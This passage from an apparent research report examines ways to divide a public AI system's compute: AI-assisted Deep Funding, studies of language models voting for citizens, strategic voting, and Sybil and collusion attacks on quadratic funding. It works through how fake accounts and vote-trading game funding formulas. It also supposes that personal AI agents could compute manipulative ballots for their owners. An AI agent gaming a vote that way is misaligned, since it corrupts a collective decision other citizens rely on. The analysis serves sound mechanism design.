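Citizens can weigh broad priorities, such as medicine against floods, but they cannot compare thousands of separate computing jobs. Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, has backed a method in which AI models make these detailed allocations and people check a sample. He put up $200,000 for a trial called Deep Funding, whose slogan, *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) reports, was "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". The trial collected its first human judgements in the winter of 2024–25.

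The trial covered about 30 core pieces of Ethereum software and some 5,000 components they depend on. Entrants submitted models that proposed how much credit each component deserved. Jurors compared pairs of projects and said which was more valuable and by what factor. According to *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, the organisers then ranked the models by how closely they matched the jurors and combined the most accurate ones into a final set of weights. In a public AI system, citizens' budgets could similarly set the hours for each broad area, and models could propose how to divide those hours among individual jobs.

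The human checks were noisy. The analysis covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair of projects, they agreed on which was more valuable 89 per cent of the time for a varied set of components, but only 63 per cent of the time for the core software, where projects were more alike. These rates come from just 28 and 60 pairs, respectively. Random answers would agree half the time. Jurors who took longer did not seem to judge better.

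Jurors also exaggerated the differences in value between projects. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a later version of the jury's software, reports that the median juror rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another. Combined with the rest of the data, that answer gave the project about a quarter of all the funding, and the juror had no way of seeing this. An operator that turns judgements into shares of compute should show people the resulting division before they confirm their answers.

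The new software, Verdict, added AI-written summaries, which jurors liked, and a suggested answer for each comparison. The suggestions make the task easier but weaken the check, because jurors who have seen a model's answer are no longer independent of it. Recruitment was harder to fix, and only about 20 people completed the process after a public launch that Buterin helped to publicise. The developer also tried simulating jurors with a language model, but the simulated jurors tended to choose the first option and give round numbers.

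In a later design, traders use prediction markets to bet on the weights, and a jury settles a sample of the bets. *Deep Funding* describes plans to allocate $350,000 this way. Whichever version an operator used, it would not replace citizens' budgets, because quadratic funding measures community preference and deep funding measures "predicted expert judgment", according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

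### AI models that vote

Buterin went further in February 2026, proposing personal AI agents that would learn from their owners' past actions and vote for them in online organisations, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival voting system, agrees that low turnout is a problem but wants people to cast their own votes, protected by cryptography. For a public AI system, such agents could spare citizens from studying a long list of projects. Whether the agents would spend the budgets as their owners wished needs testing, and the evidence so far from participatory budgeting is discouraging.

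In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) asked two language models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, to vote in place of each of the 180 Zurich students who had voted on 24 projects, with and without a description of the student's district and interests. With the description, GPT-4 matched roughly two of a student's five choices, compared with about one for random picks. It was better at predicting each project's overall popularity. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, it scored 0.39 without the descriptions and 0.54 with them.

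The errors were systematic. Without descriptions, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, perhaps because of an assumption about what students like. LLaMA-2 favoured cheap projects. Changing the order or numbering of the list changed both models' collective rankings, even though each ballot came with a convincing explanation. The models' ballots were also too similar to one another. When given the descriptions, GPT-4 followed them too closely, while real students gave about half their votes to projects outside their own district or favourite category. Such a proxy would make citizens look more self-interested than they are.

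*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found an even larger gap between simple and complicated votes. On a measure that compares options in pairs, AI ballots matched individual human ballots 82 per cent of the time in American presidential elections, 27 per cent in a hypothetical budgeting vote in Aarau and 5 per cent in the real Aarau vote. A conventional prediction model did slightly better than the language models. The sets of winning projects matched much better than the ballots, and the errors affected the results less under Equal Shares than under the greedy rule. Part of that advantage came from Equal Shares selecting more projects, but about two-thirds remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

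They also tested whether AI could stand in for people who do not vote. They removed voters with low engagement, trust or digital literacy, then replaced them with AI ballots. This often brought the result closer to the original, especially under Equal Shares. But these people had voted and answered a detailed survey. Real abstainers may think differently, and an operator would know much less about them.

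Prediction works better when the question is simpler. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies. The best model correctly predicted 77 per cent of the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for others. A random 5 per cent sample explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the policies' popularity, and adding predicted choices raised this to about 75 per cent. This supports using AI with a small survey to estimate what a whole population wants, which requires much less accuracy about each individual than voting for them does.

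All these experiments used models that are now old. Newer models may predict ballots better, but they will not necessarily remove the bias. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model on three American presidential elections. Claude correctly predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes in 2020 and came within about three points of the overall result. Yet it underestimated Democratic support among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points across the three elections, and made the gap between men and women about three times too large. If predicted budgets in the invented town were off by ten points for 50 men, about 50 GPU-hours would go to the wrong projects.

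Running Claude five times did not help, because it gave the same answer each time for more than 99 per cent of voters. When it was told to represent racial groups fairly, its largest racial error roughly doubled in two of the elections. Leaving gender out of the voter's description cut the largest gender error by 42 per cent in 2020, but leaving out race made the racial errors worse. An operator would therefore have to test the agents group by group against real ballots, so many people would still have to vote.

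A more modest use is to predict which proposals will be popular, rather than how each person will vote. Zambrano and colleagues did this for Toulouse and Wrocław, using project descriptions and the results of an earlier vote. On the same scale from 0 to 1, their best predictions scored 0.36 for Toulouse and 0.51 for Wrocław. In Toulouse, a simple statistical method did as well as the language models, and GPT-4 ranked expensive projects too highly. The researchers recommend such predictions only as a first ranking for human reviewers. Proposers could learn to write descriptions that the model ranks highly, and Equal Shares requires individual ballots, which these predictions don't provide.

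Citizens could correct their own agents, but few people seem to do so. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interviewed their users and then took part in discussions for them. Agents acting on their own produced more similar opinions than agents that had interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users could edit anything their agent had written and received weekly reminders, yet only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the similarity of the opinions suggests that many had something to correct. It is therefore safer for an agent to draft a ballot that the citizen must confirm than to cast one that counts unless she objects, although a draft doesn't help people who never open it.

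## Do people spend their budgets strategically?

Even when a citizen fills in her own ballot, she may vote strategically, misstating her preferences to get a better result. The counting rule determines whether this can work, and people are more likely to try it when the opportunity is easy to see. A citizen acting alone can exaggerate what she wants, or leave others to fund something she wants too.

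### Exaggerating

Suppose ten citizens divide an AI system's hours between medicine and floods, and the operator takes the mean of their ballots. Nine ask for an average of 70 per cent for medicine, and the tenth wants 60. Medicine gets 69 per cent if she writes 60, but 63 if she writes zero, which is much closer to what she wants.

Among 100 citizens, the same lie would move the mean by only 0.6 points, and in a whole country the effect would be too small to notice. But there is no penalty for lying, and everyone else can exaggerate too. Suppose five of the ten want 80 per cent for medicine and five want 60. If everyone votes honestly, the mean is 70. If the first five write 100 and the other five write 20, the mean is 60, and nobody could get a result they prefer by changing only their own ballot.

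Using the median removes the reason to exaggerate. Since ten ballots have no single middle one, the operator adds a fixed ballot at 50 per cent. Suppose the median of the 11 ballots is 70 when the tenth citizen honestly writes 60. Writing zero instead would leave it at 70, because her ballot was already below the median. She could only move the median by writing more than 70, which would push it further from what she wants.

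*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, by Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Vaughan, builds on this idea and describes the median rules using artificial "phantom" ballots. It starts from a theorem by the economist Moulin for two spending areas, which covers rules that treat all voters alike and in which a small change to a ballot never causes a sudden jump in the result. Honesty is always a voter's best choice under such a rule if and only if the rule takes the median of the n real ballots and n + 1 phantoms. With evenly spaced phantoms, the five citizens who want 80 per cent for medicine and the five who want 60 get 60 by voting honestly. They would get the same result under the mean by exaggerating, but under the median rule nobody needs to work out how much to exaggerate.

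With three or more areas, the phantoms have to move, but this doesn't give voters a new way to cheat. The proof has two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay still while a citizen replaces her honest ballot with a false one. Any median that moves must move away from her ideal, as it does with two areas. In the second, the phantoms move until the medians again add up to 100 per cent. This may bring the result closer to her ideal, but never by more than the first step moved it away.

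The theorem assumes that a citizen judges a result by adding up how far each area's share is from her ideal. Someone who cares much more about medicine than about the other areas might still gain by lying. Freeman and his co-authors also proved that only one rule in their family is always efficient (Pareto-optimal), the one that lets the majority in the invented town take everything. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) later found truthful rules outside this family, but showed that they cannot offer better fairness guarantees.

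### Letting others pay

The Method of Equal Shares can give citizens a reason to hide their support for a project. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have ten hours. All three want project P, which needs 15 hours, and Ana also wants project Q, which needs ten. If they vote honestly, each contributes five hours to P, and Ana's remaining five are not enough for Q. If she leaves P off her ballot, Ben and Cleo contribute 7.5 hours each to P, and she spends her ten hours on Q. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) calls it free-riding when a voter hides her support for something that will win without her.

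Equal Shares is normally used with a completion rule, and here the add-one rule would remove Ana's reason to lie. It would raise each account to 15 hours, enough to fund both projects, which together need 25 of the 30 hours in the real budget. But suppose Ben also wants his own project, R, which needs ten hours. With honest ballots and 15 hours each, the count would fund all three projects. That would take 35 hours, which is over budget, so add-one goes back to funding P alone. Ana can again get both P and Q by hiding her support for P. If Ben hides his too, Cleo doesn't have enough hours to fund P by herself, so the count funds Q and R, and Cleo, who voted honestly, gets nothing.

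One person's free-riding makes less difference in a larger vote. In the version of the invented town with a timetable planner for schools, the flood group fell 20 hours short of funding its project because five of its members had each spent four hours of their budgets on the planner. If one of the five had hidden her support for the planner, the group would still have been 17 hours short. All five would have had to coordinate to hide their support.

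### Why approval ballots leave room for lies

Some opportunities to lie are unavoidable when people can only approve or disapprove of each area. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that divide a budget using such ballots, and measures a voter's benefit by the total share that goes to areas she approves. It proves that when there are at least six voters and four areas, no rule can be efficient and truthful and also give every voter a positive share. A rule is efficient if no other division would help one voter without hurting another, and truthful if no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ballot, whatever the others do. A voter gets a positive share if some of the budget goes to an area she approves.

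That proof, found with a computer, works through 386 sets of ballots. A much shorter proof needs only five voters, but it also assumes that the rule treats all voters alike and all areas alike. Here is the shorter proof, with research areas in place of numbered projects.

| Citizen | Honest ballot | Ballot after citizen 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine | Medicine |
| 2 | Medicine, language | Medicine, language |
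| 3 | Medicine, schools | Medicine, schools |
| 4 | Floods, language | Floods, language |
| 5 | Medicine, floods | Floods, schools |

With the honest ballots, swapping the names "floods" and "language" only makes citizens 2 and 5 trade places. The two areas must therefore get equal shares. Citizen 4 approves only these two, so both shares must be above zero. Since language gets something, citizen 5's two areas get less than the whole budget.

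Now citizen 5 claims to want floods and schools. Swapping "language" and "schools" exchanges the ballots of citizens 2 and 3, and those of citizens 4 and 5, so the two areas must get equal shares. If each got 10 per cent, then according to the ballots, moving the language share to medicine and the schools share to floods would benefit citizen 1 without hurting anyone else. An efficient rule therefore gives language and schools nothing, and the whole budget goes to medicine and floods. Citizen 5 gets exactly what she wanted by lying.

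Any two of the properties are compatible, as these rules show.

| Rule | Efficient | Positive share for everyone | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything to the most approved area | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give each voter's equal share to the most popular area she approves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product rule | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle rule wastes some benefit. If the ballots in the last column of the first table were honest, the rule would give medicine 60 per cent, floods 20, and language and schools 10 each. Giving 70 per cent to medicine and 30 to floods would be better for citizen 1 and just as good for everyone else.

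The theorem does not cover how much a liar can gain. Under the Nash product rule, which picks the division with the largest product of everyone's benefits, citizen 5's lie raises the share going to her areas from 87 to 100 per cent, a gain of about 15 per cent. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that nobody can more than double her benefit by lying under this rule. Under three other rules they studied, the largest possible gain grows with the number of voters or projects.

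Aziz and his co-authors also simulated votes with ten projects and up to 100 voters. In almost every vote under the Nash product rule, someone could gain by lying, but the voter who stood to gain most would have gained less than 20 per cent on average, and would have needed to know everyone else's ballot. A public operator could reasonably accept this in exchange for a rule that is efficient and leaves nobody out.

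### What people do when lying pays

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, divided 100 units among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more money the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used a scaled median, which takes the median for each project and then scales all three proportionally so that they add up to 100.

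When ballots were combined by taking the mean, none of the 288 results matched what honest ballots would have produced. Participants exaggerated much as theory predicts, at least where the best exaggeration was easy to work out. Under the scaled median, 14 per cent of the results matched the honest outcome. That share is still small, but a single false ballot can change a result, and many participants misreported in ways that made no difference.

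Some participants could also gain by lying under the scaled median, but the right lie was hard to find. In one set-up, the first participant's ideal was 20, 20 and 60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. She could get exactly what she wanted by asking for 35, 35 and 30, even though this meant requesting only half of what she wanted for the third project. The medians would then be 10, 10 and 30, which doubled to 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants who could have gained from a lie like this managed it.

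People seem to vote strategically much less outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann reached this conclusion in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), for which they invited 510 students to take part in a real vote at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each of the 30 groups of 17 students had €100 to divide between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. Turnout did not differ significantly between the rules, so the researchers found no clear sign that the median, which is harder to follow, put people off voting.

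The campus vote is a better guide to how citizens would behave, because the students had their own opinions, knew little about the other ballots and weren't paid for getting their way. But they had little at stake. The parent of a sick child has much more reason to exaggerate when the vote decides how many hours a cancer model gets.

Preliminary searches found no study of strategic voting by individuals in a city's participatory budget. Such a study would be difficult, because a resident who leaves a popular playground off her ballot may be free-riding on other people's votes or may not want the playground. Researchers would need a separate, trustworthy record of what she wants.

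### Bidding for courses and saving votes

Some universities give each student the same number of points to bid for places on courses. Suppose a student has 100 points and most wants to take a philosophy seminar, but expects it to have spare places. Her second choice, a statistics course, is always full. She should bid one point on philosophy and 99 on statistics. This may get her into both courses, but the university would be wrong to conclude that she cares 99 times as much about statistics.

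The same problem arises if an operator uses citizens' credits as weights in an AI system's objective function. A citizen who expects flood forecasting to win easily will spend her credits elsewhere, even if floods worry her most, so her spending is a poor measure of how much she values each area. The operator would learn more by separately asking people how important each area is and leaving their answers out of the count, though people would have less reason to answer carefully.

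Storable votes let people save votes for the decisions they care about most. A committee member with three votes for three decisions could cast one on each, or save all three for the last. The best choice is hard to calculate because it depends on what the other members are likely to do. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested in the laboratory whether people could use their votes well enough for the system to work roughly as theory predicts. Casella and Sanchez wrote in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that laboratory experiments and other studies had found storable votes promising, but that nobody had yet tested them on actual political decisions.

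### Four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez tried storable and quadratic votes with 647 Californians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants voted on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Each participant also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each one mattered to them.

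Half the participants then received one bonus vote to add to whichever proposition they chose, a simplified form of storable voting. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. Voting on fewer propositions made each vote stronger but reduced the total weight, from 4 for four votes to 2 for one.

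Most people used the bonus vote sensibly, with 74 per cent adding it to the proposition they had rated most important. Participants did less well with quadratic voting. Given their own ratings, the single heavy vote was in theory the best choice for 24 per cent of them, but 40 per cent chose it. Those who did gave up influence over three propositions, and many of them would have done better to spread their votes.

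These departures from theory look more like mistakes than attempts to game the system. A shrewd voter might add her bonus vote to the closest contest, where it is most likely to matter. Casella and Sanchez estimated that only 4 per cent of people did this (with a plausible range from zero to 14 per cent) and that 23 per cent chose more or less at random.

All four results were the same as under ordinary majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half of their sample. They used the importance points to score the results on a scale where 0 is the expected result of deciding by coin toss and 100 is the best possible result.

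| How people vote | Bonus-vote sample | Quadratic-vote sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 72 | 95 |
| New system, with votes as people cast them | 80 | 98 |
| New system, with votes as theory recommends | 92 | nearly 100 |

In the bonus-vote sample, imperfect voting lost 12 of the 20 points that the new system could have added. The differences are not statistically significant, so the exact figures deserve little weight. When the researchers made people use their extra votes at random, the average score was about the same as under majority voting. This suggests that confusion can waste the advantage of these systems without making them worse than an ordinary vote on average.

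Confusion can still produce bad results in some cases. In 36 per cent of the simulated elections where the quadratic votes people actually cast let a minority win, the result was worse overall than under majority rule. This share fell to 17 per cent when everyone also had an ordinary vote on each proposition. A public operator that gave citizens credits could also give them an ordinary vote on each project, so that a citizen who spent all her credits on one project would still have some say over the others.

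### Strategy or confusion?

Among people acting alone, confusion appears to be a more common problem than strategic spending. In the California survey, far more people seem to have placed their bonus vote at random than aimed it at the closest contest. The researchers had picked propositions that the average participant would find clear, which would be harder to do with AI projects. People who don't understand what a project would do, such as a model of nuclear waste, would struggle to exaggerate their support for it.

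But the harm also depends on whether the effects of mistakes and exaggeration cancel out. Random mistakes partly do in a large vote, while exaggeration can shift the result if people on one side do it more. Mistakes that everyone tends to make, such as choosing familiar projects, don't cancel out either. Strategy is most clearly the greater danger when the result is the mean of people's answers, because anyone can see that writing 100 has more effect than writing 60.

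An operator can estimate the effect of random mistakes with a test from *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023). The test adds random errors to the real ballots and finds the error rate at which the set of winning projects has at least a 50% chance of changing. If a few mistaken votes would be enough to change the result, the operator should check whether voters understood the ballot before committing a year of compute. The test cannot detect errors that many voters share.

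### Running totals and repeated rounds

Publishing totals during a vote makes it much easier to vote strategically. The tenth citizen learns that the other nine average 70 per cent, and Ana learns that project P is safe without her. Kube and Puppe (2009) studied this in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* using the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its place on each ballot. Surprisingly few participants tried to manipulate the result, even when they knew what the others wanted. Significantly more did so when they could also see how the others had voted.

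Other evidence on the effect of information is less clear. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, the share of results that matched the main strategic prediction rose from 5 to 14 per cent when participants learned one another's ideals. But those rounds always came last, so practice may explain part of the rise. At the end of the California survey, Casella and Sanchez showed participants the results of an earlier poll and let them change their answers, but very few did. However, a voter learns much less from a poll of strangers than from a live count. Keeping totals secret until voting closes is the safest course.

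Secrecy is harder to maintain across repeated rounds because citizens need to see the results to hold the operator to account. If a popular health project wins comfortably every year under Equal Shares, its supporters can learn to leave it off their ballots, and it loses if too many do. Repeated rounds also help honest voters, who find out which projects delivered and how the ballot works. Repeated rounds are probably worth having, but the operator should watch for projects that lose votes even though people still say in surveys that they want them.

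Personal AI agents could change this balance. Participants in the laboratory failed to find the lie that would have turned 12.5, 12.5 and 75 into 20, 20 and 60, but a computer could find it quickly with a good forecast of the other ballots. Past results and published surveys would help an agent make that forecast. If citizens let agents fill in their ballots, the low rates of manipulation in these experiments would no longer be very reassuring. A rule that is truthful in theory would then be more valuable than one that people merely find hard to exploit.

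## Can groups or fake accounts buy the result?

One citizen has little influence on the result of a large vote, but she can gain more by taking part under several names (a Sybil attack) or by coordinating with other people, perhaps for money. Quadratic funding is unusually vulnerable to both because a project's total depends on how many people contribute as well as how much they give.

### One person with many accounts

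Suppose someone splits a contribution of c equally among k accounts. Each account gives c/k, so the project's total is

(k × √(c/k))² = kc.

Splitting 25 credits over five accounts therefore raises the project's funding from 25 credits to 125.

The fraud is worse when people contribute money and can set up sham projects of their own. Buterin and colleagues describe a pool that pays a tenth of what the formula requires, where a person posing as 20 people doubles her money and one posing as ten breaks even. Their calculation leaves out the contributions themselves, which platforms such as Gitcoin pass on to the project. If the project is her own, she gets those back and any match is profit, so two accounts are enough to make money.

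Charging a fee for each account does not solve the problem. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues studied online organisations whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy (*Concave is the New Linear*, 2026). Under a quadratic rule, an account holding w tokens gets √w votes. If each account has a fee of f tokens, an attacker with A tokens gets the most votes by spending f on each account's fee and leaving another f in the account. She then has A/(2f) accounts with √f votes each, or A/(2√f) votes in total. Her votes therefore grow in proportion to her money, which the square root was meant to prevent. Quadrupling the fee only halves her votes.

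Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent votes at each of five organisations. An attacker who split tokens among fake accounts could have matched all the votes cast for between 1,172 and 4,039 times less under the quadratic rule than under one vote per token, where splitting gains nothing. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average cost would have fallen from $303 million to $75,000. These figures assume that nobody checks identities and that honest voters would not turn out in greater numbers to resist the attack.

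When everyone gets an equal budget, each fake account brings a whole new budget with it. Under vouchers or the Method of Equal Shares, the fraudster gains only that budget, without a multiplier, but it can still be worth having. Suppose someone in the invented town registers five fake citizens, who all support a 47-hour project that nobody else wants. The town now divides its 1,000 hours among 105 accounts, so each gets 9.52, and the five have just enough to fund their project. The supporters of flood forecasting have only 286 of the 300 hours they need, and the speech group has 143 of its 150. Both projects fail unless the town uses add-one completion. In a city with a long list of projects, the greedy rule would normally leave a project with five votes unfunded. Equal Shares funds a project if its supporters' budgets can cover it, so a small group of fake accounts can succeed.

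### Projects that back each other

Real people can get a similar effect by exchanging contributions. Pasquini considers two project owners who each have, say, $100 to give. If each gives it all to her own project, neither gains. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives (2 × √50)² = $200, and each owner gains $100. But if one owner puts all her money into her own project while her partner still splits hers, the first owner's project receives $291. She gains $191, and her partner loses $50. Each owner does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does.

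The deal can last if the rounds repeat with no known end, because an owner who cheats loses future exchanges. In 2020 Gitcoin held a round every two or three months. Large groups can also tolerate some cheating. Suppose an owner spreads her money, c, equally over 25 projects, and a fraction a of their owners return the favour. If the pool pays the full match, her project receives

(25a × √(c/25))² = 25a²c.

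She breaks even when 25a² = 1, so only five of her 25 partners (20 per cent) need to keep their word. When money is scarce and the pool pays a twentieth of the match, which was realistic for Gitcoin, she needs about 60 per cent of them to do so. Exchanges are most profitable between projects in different categories, because these do not compete for the same matching pool.

Pasquini looked for project teams that funded each other in Gitcoin's seventh and eighth rounds. At least two in ten contributions that teams made to other projects were reciprocated. He considers this a lower bound, since the data may miss some links between people and projects. This does not prove collusion, because people who write related software use one another's work and have good reasons to support it.

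### Trades between verified voters

Identity checks cannot stop these exchanges, because everyone involved is a real person. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows this for Optimism, an Ethereum-related network that pays projects after they prove useful. A selected group of voters divides the money, and none of them can have a second account. Optimism used quadratic voting in the first round.

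Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each and care about different projects. If each voter spends all her tokens on her own project, it gets √100 = 10 votes. If they agree to split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1 votes. The agreement increases each project's votes by a factor of √2, at everyone else's expense. Quadratic funding squares the sum of the square roots, so the same agreement doubles a project's total, as it did for Pasquini's project owners.

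Optimism's second round used the mean instead. If the mean includes every voter, the trade gains nothing, because 50 plus 50 is still 100. If it leaves out voters who gave a project nothing, Yu and colleagues point out that opponents can lower the project's mean by giving it tiny amounts. When 20 people have supported a project, five opponents can lower its mean by a fifth this way. Counting blanks as zeros prevents this, but it doesn't work with the median, which would drop to zero for any project that most voters left blank.

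Trades of this kind are not always unfair. With ten credits each, quadratic funding gave flood forecasting 217 of the town's hours and the speech model 54. Suppose all 45 supporters of these two projects agree to give six credits to floods and four to speech. Flood forecasting rises to 241 hours and the speech model to 160, enough to finish it, while the majority's two projects fall from 729 hours to 599. The 45 citizens have raised their share of the hours from 27 per cent to 40, which is still less than their share of the population. The majority was already benefiting from the same effect, simply because its members like the same two projects. The agreement looks more like a political coalition than a fraud, but a rule whose result depends on who has made such a deal is a poor way to find out what citizens want.

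Under vouchers, the same agreement would only move 30 hours from flood forecasting to the speech model.

### Paying for votes

Linear rules do not stop people from buying votes. A company that can direct the hours to its own work might value a ten-hour voucher at $30, and a citizen with no strong view about any project might sell hers for $5.

A promise to share the proceeds is not enough to keep a large group cooperating. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a joint project and each receive $10,000 back from a pool that pays a tenth of the formula's total. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 loses only $199 of her share, so she ends up $801 better off. If enough members do this, the scheme collapses. A serious buyer therefore has to pay for individual votes and check that each seller delivered.

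*Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* (Buterin, 2020) describes blatant offers of bribes on Gitcoin, people impersonating projects and many contributions that had clearly come from a single source of funds. Gitcoin also let users report anyone who invited them to cheat, so a group that recruited strangers risked being reported. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) counts around 35 reports in the eighth round.

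City participatory budgets seem to have had less trouble with fraud, or the trouble has had less publicity. A preliminary search found no documented case of fake voters or bought votes in one, though local newspapers may have covered some. The nearest American example is the deceptive collection of vouchers in Seattle. Cities may have had less trouble probably partly because they build the winning projects themselves, so a fraudster cannot take the money, although a contractor or landowner might profit. A public AI system would have the same protection if its own staff ran the winning projects. If it gave hours to outside teams, they could use them for something else, and its risk would be closer to Gitcoin's.

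### What Gitcoin found

Gitcoin's records are the best evidence of how common fake accounts become when money is at stake and anyone can join. The counts below come from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*, which covers rounds in 2021 and 2022. The estimates come from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* and Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021).

| Round | Donors flagged as fake | Share of all donors | Estimated share that were fake |
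|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5% | 6% |
| 12 | 8,100 | 30% | 16% or 26% |
| 13 | 2,071 | 12% | 14% |
| 14 | 16,073 | 36% | 22% |
| 15 | 9,176 | 23% | none given |

Flagged donors' gifts still reached the projects but no longer received matching funds. In round 15, these donors made a third of the donations but gave only 17 per cent of the money, as one would expect from people splitting small sums. The dollar amounts are less reliable than the counts. Gitcoin put suspect donations in round 14 at $879,000 in one report and $337,000 in the other.

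To find fake accounts, reviewers checked a sample, simple rules picked out known patterns, and a machine-learning model classified the rest. In round 14, reviewers flagged 641 accounts, the rules 6,074 and the model 9,358. Gitcoin estimated from the reviewers' sample that the round had about 9,900 fake accounts. If that estimate was right, more than 6,000 of the flagged accounts belonged to genuine donors. Gitcoin had cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000 to save money, and the model then relied too heavily on the simple rules.

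The estimates are uncertain too, because nobody knew for sure which accounts were fake. For round 12, Bernardineli's estimate is 26 per cent with the accounts that reviewers had singled out for removal, and 16 per cent without them.

When Gitcoin removed suspect donors from round 15, 68 projects gained more than $1,000 each in matching money, and some nearly doubled their match. Another 26 lost more than $1,000 each. Gitcoin also uncovered a ring of 33 projects that stood to collect a total of $250,000.

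Many of the fake donors wanted free tokens rather than matching money. Cryptocurrency projects sometimes give tokens to early supporters, so people opened extra accounts and donated in the hope of collecting several rewards. This diverted matching money just as a deliberate attack would, and it cast suspicion on innocent projects. In *Sybil Defence Ideas for Gitcoin and Grant Owners*, the team behind one such project, Fileverse, describes having to prove that it had not created the fake accounts that donated to it. If an operator disqualifies projects for having fake supporters, a project's rivals have a reason to donate to it from fake accounts.

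Gitcoin repeatedly changed its defences. From the tenth round, donations from people who had not verified their identity earned half the normal match, while donations from people who had verified it in several ways earned up to one and a half times the normal match, according to Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding is under Sybil attack*. By round 15, Gitcoin had replaced the detection model with a set of separate scoring tools. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) describes a round that used no secret blacklist and relied on a public identity score and a matching formula that discounts similar donors. Later that year, Giveth used both the score and the formula but still searched the data by hand for fake donors who had passed the checks.

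Caps on what one project can receive limit the damage from any single fraud, but they give fraudsters a reason to run several projects. Many of the projects Gitcoin removed in round 15 were collecting matching funds from more than one pool, and some had reached their caps.

### Discounting people who give alike

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019), Buterin proposed a way to limit collusion without deciding who is guilty. The ordinary match is a sum over all pairs of donors, in which each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to a project that both support. Pairwise matching multiplies that amount by

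M/(M + T),

where T measures how much the two donors give to the same projects (the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all projects) and M is a number the operator sets. The more two people give together, the less the pool adds.

If M is $10 and two donors give $10 each to one project, their match is $10, down from $20 under the ordinary formula. If they give $1,000 each, it falls from $2,000 to $19.80. Their match can never exceed $20, however much they give. This stops a few rich colluders from emptying the pool, but it barely affects a large number of small accounts. A hundred accounts that each give $1 to the same project would attract $9,900 under the ordinary formula and $9,000 under this one. When a contributor to the *Pairwise coordination subsidies* discussion recalculated Gitcoin's seventh round, most of the reductions were $100 or less.

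In late 2023, Gitcoin adopted a formula that sorts donors into groups and adds to a project's match only when members of different groups support it. Miller and colleagues, who designed the formula, report that 32 of the next 38 rounds used it alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding. Since Gitcoin knew little about its donors, it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* tested the formula by splitting the donations of each project's top ten donors among up to 1,000 new accounts. No project gained more than 0.2 percentage points of funding. But those accounts only divided up existing donations, and a careful attacker would give each account a different list of projects.

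This protection has a serious drawback for people who support only one project. All of a project's donors belong to that project's group, so the formula can distinguish them only by the other projects they support. In the version Miller and colleagues describe, someone who gives to only one project attracts no match for it. A parent who put all ten of her credits into a childhood cancer model would add nothing to its match, although letting people concentrate on what matters most to them is one of the main reasons for having budgets.

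Genuine communities also look coordinated. A reader of Buterin's proposal objected that people who care about the climate would keep supporting the same projects and lose influence as a result. Buterin replied that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate, so they need the subsidy less, and that a cause with supporters from many backgrounds would do well. One volunteer told Miller and colleagues that donors who had watched projects deliver over several rounds, and had independently reached the same conclusion about them, were losing influence because they agreed.

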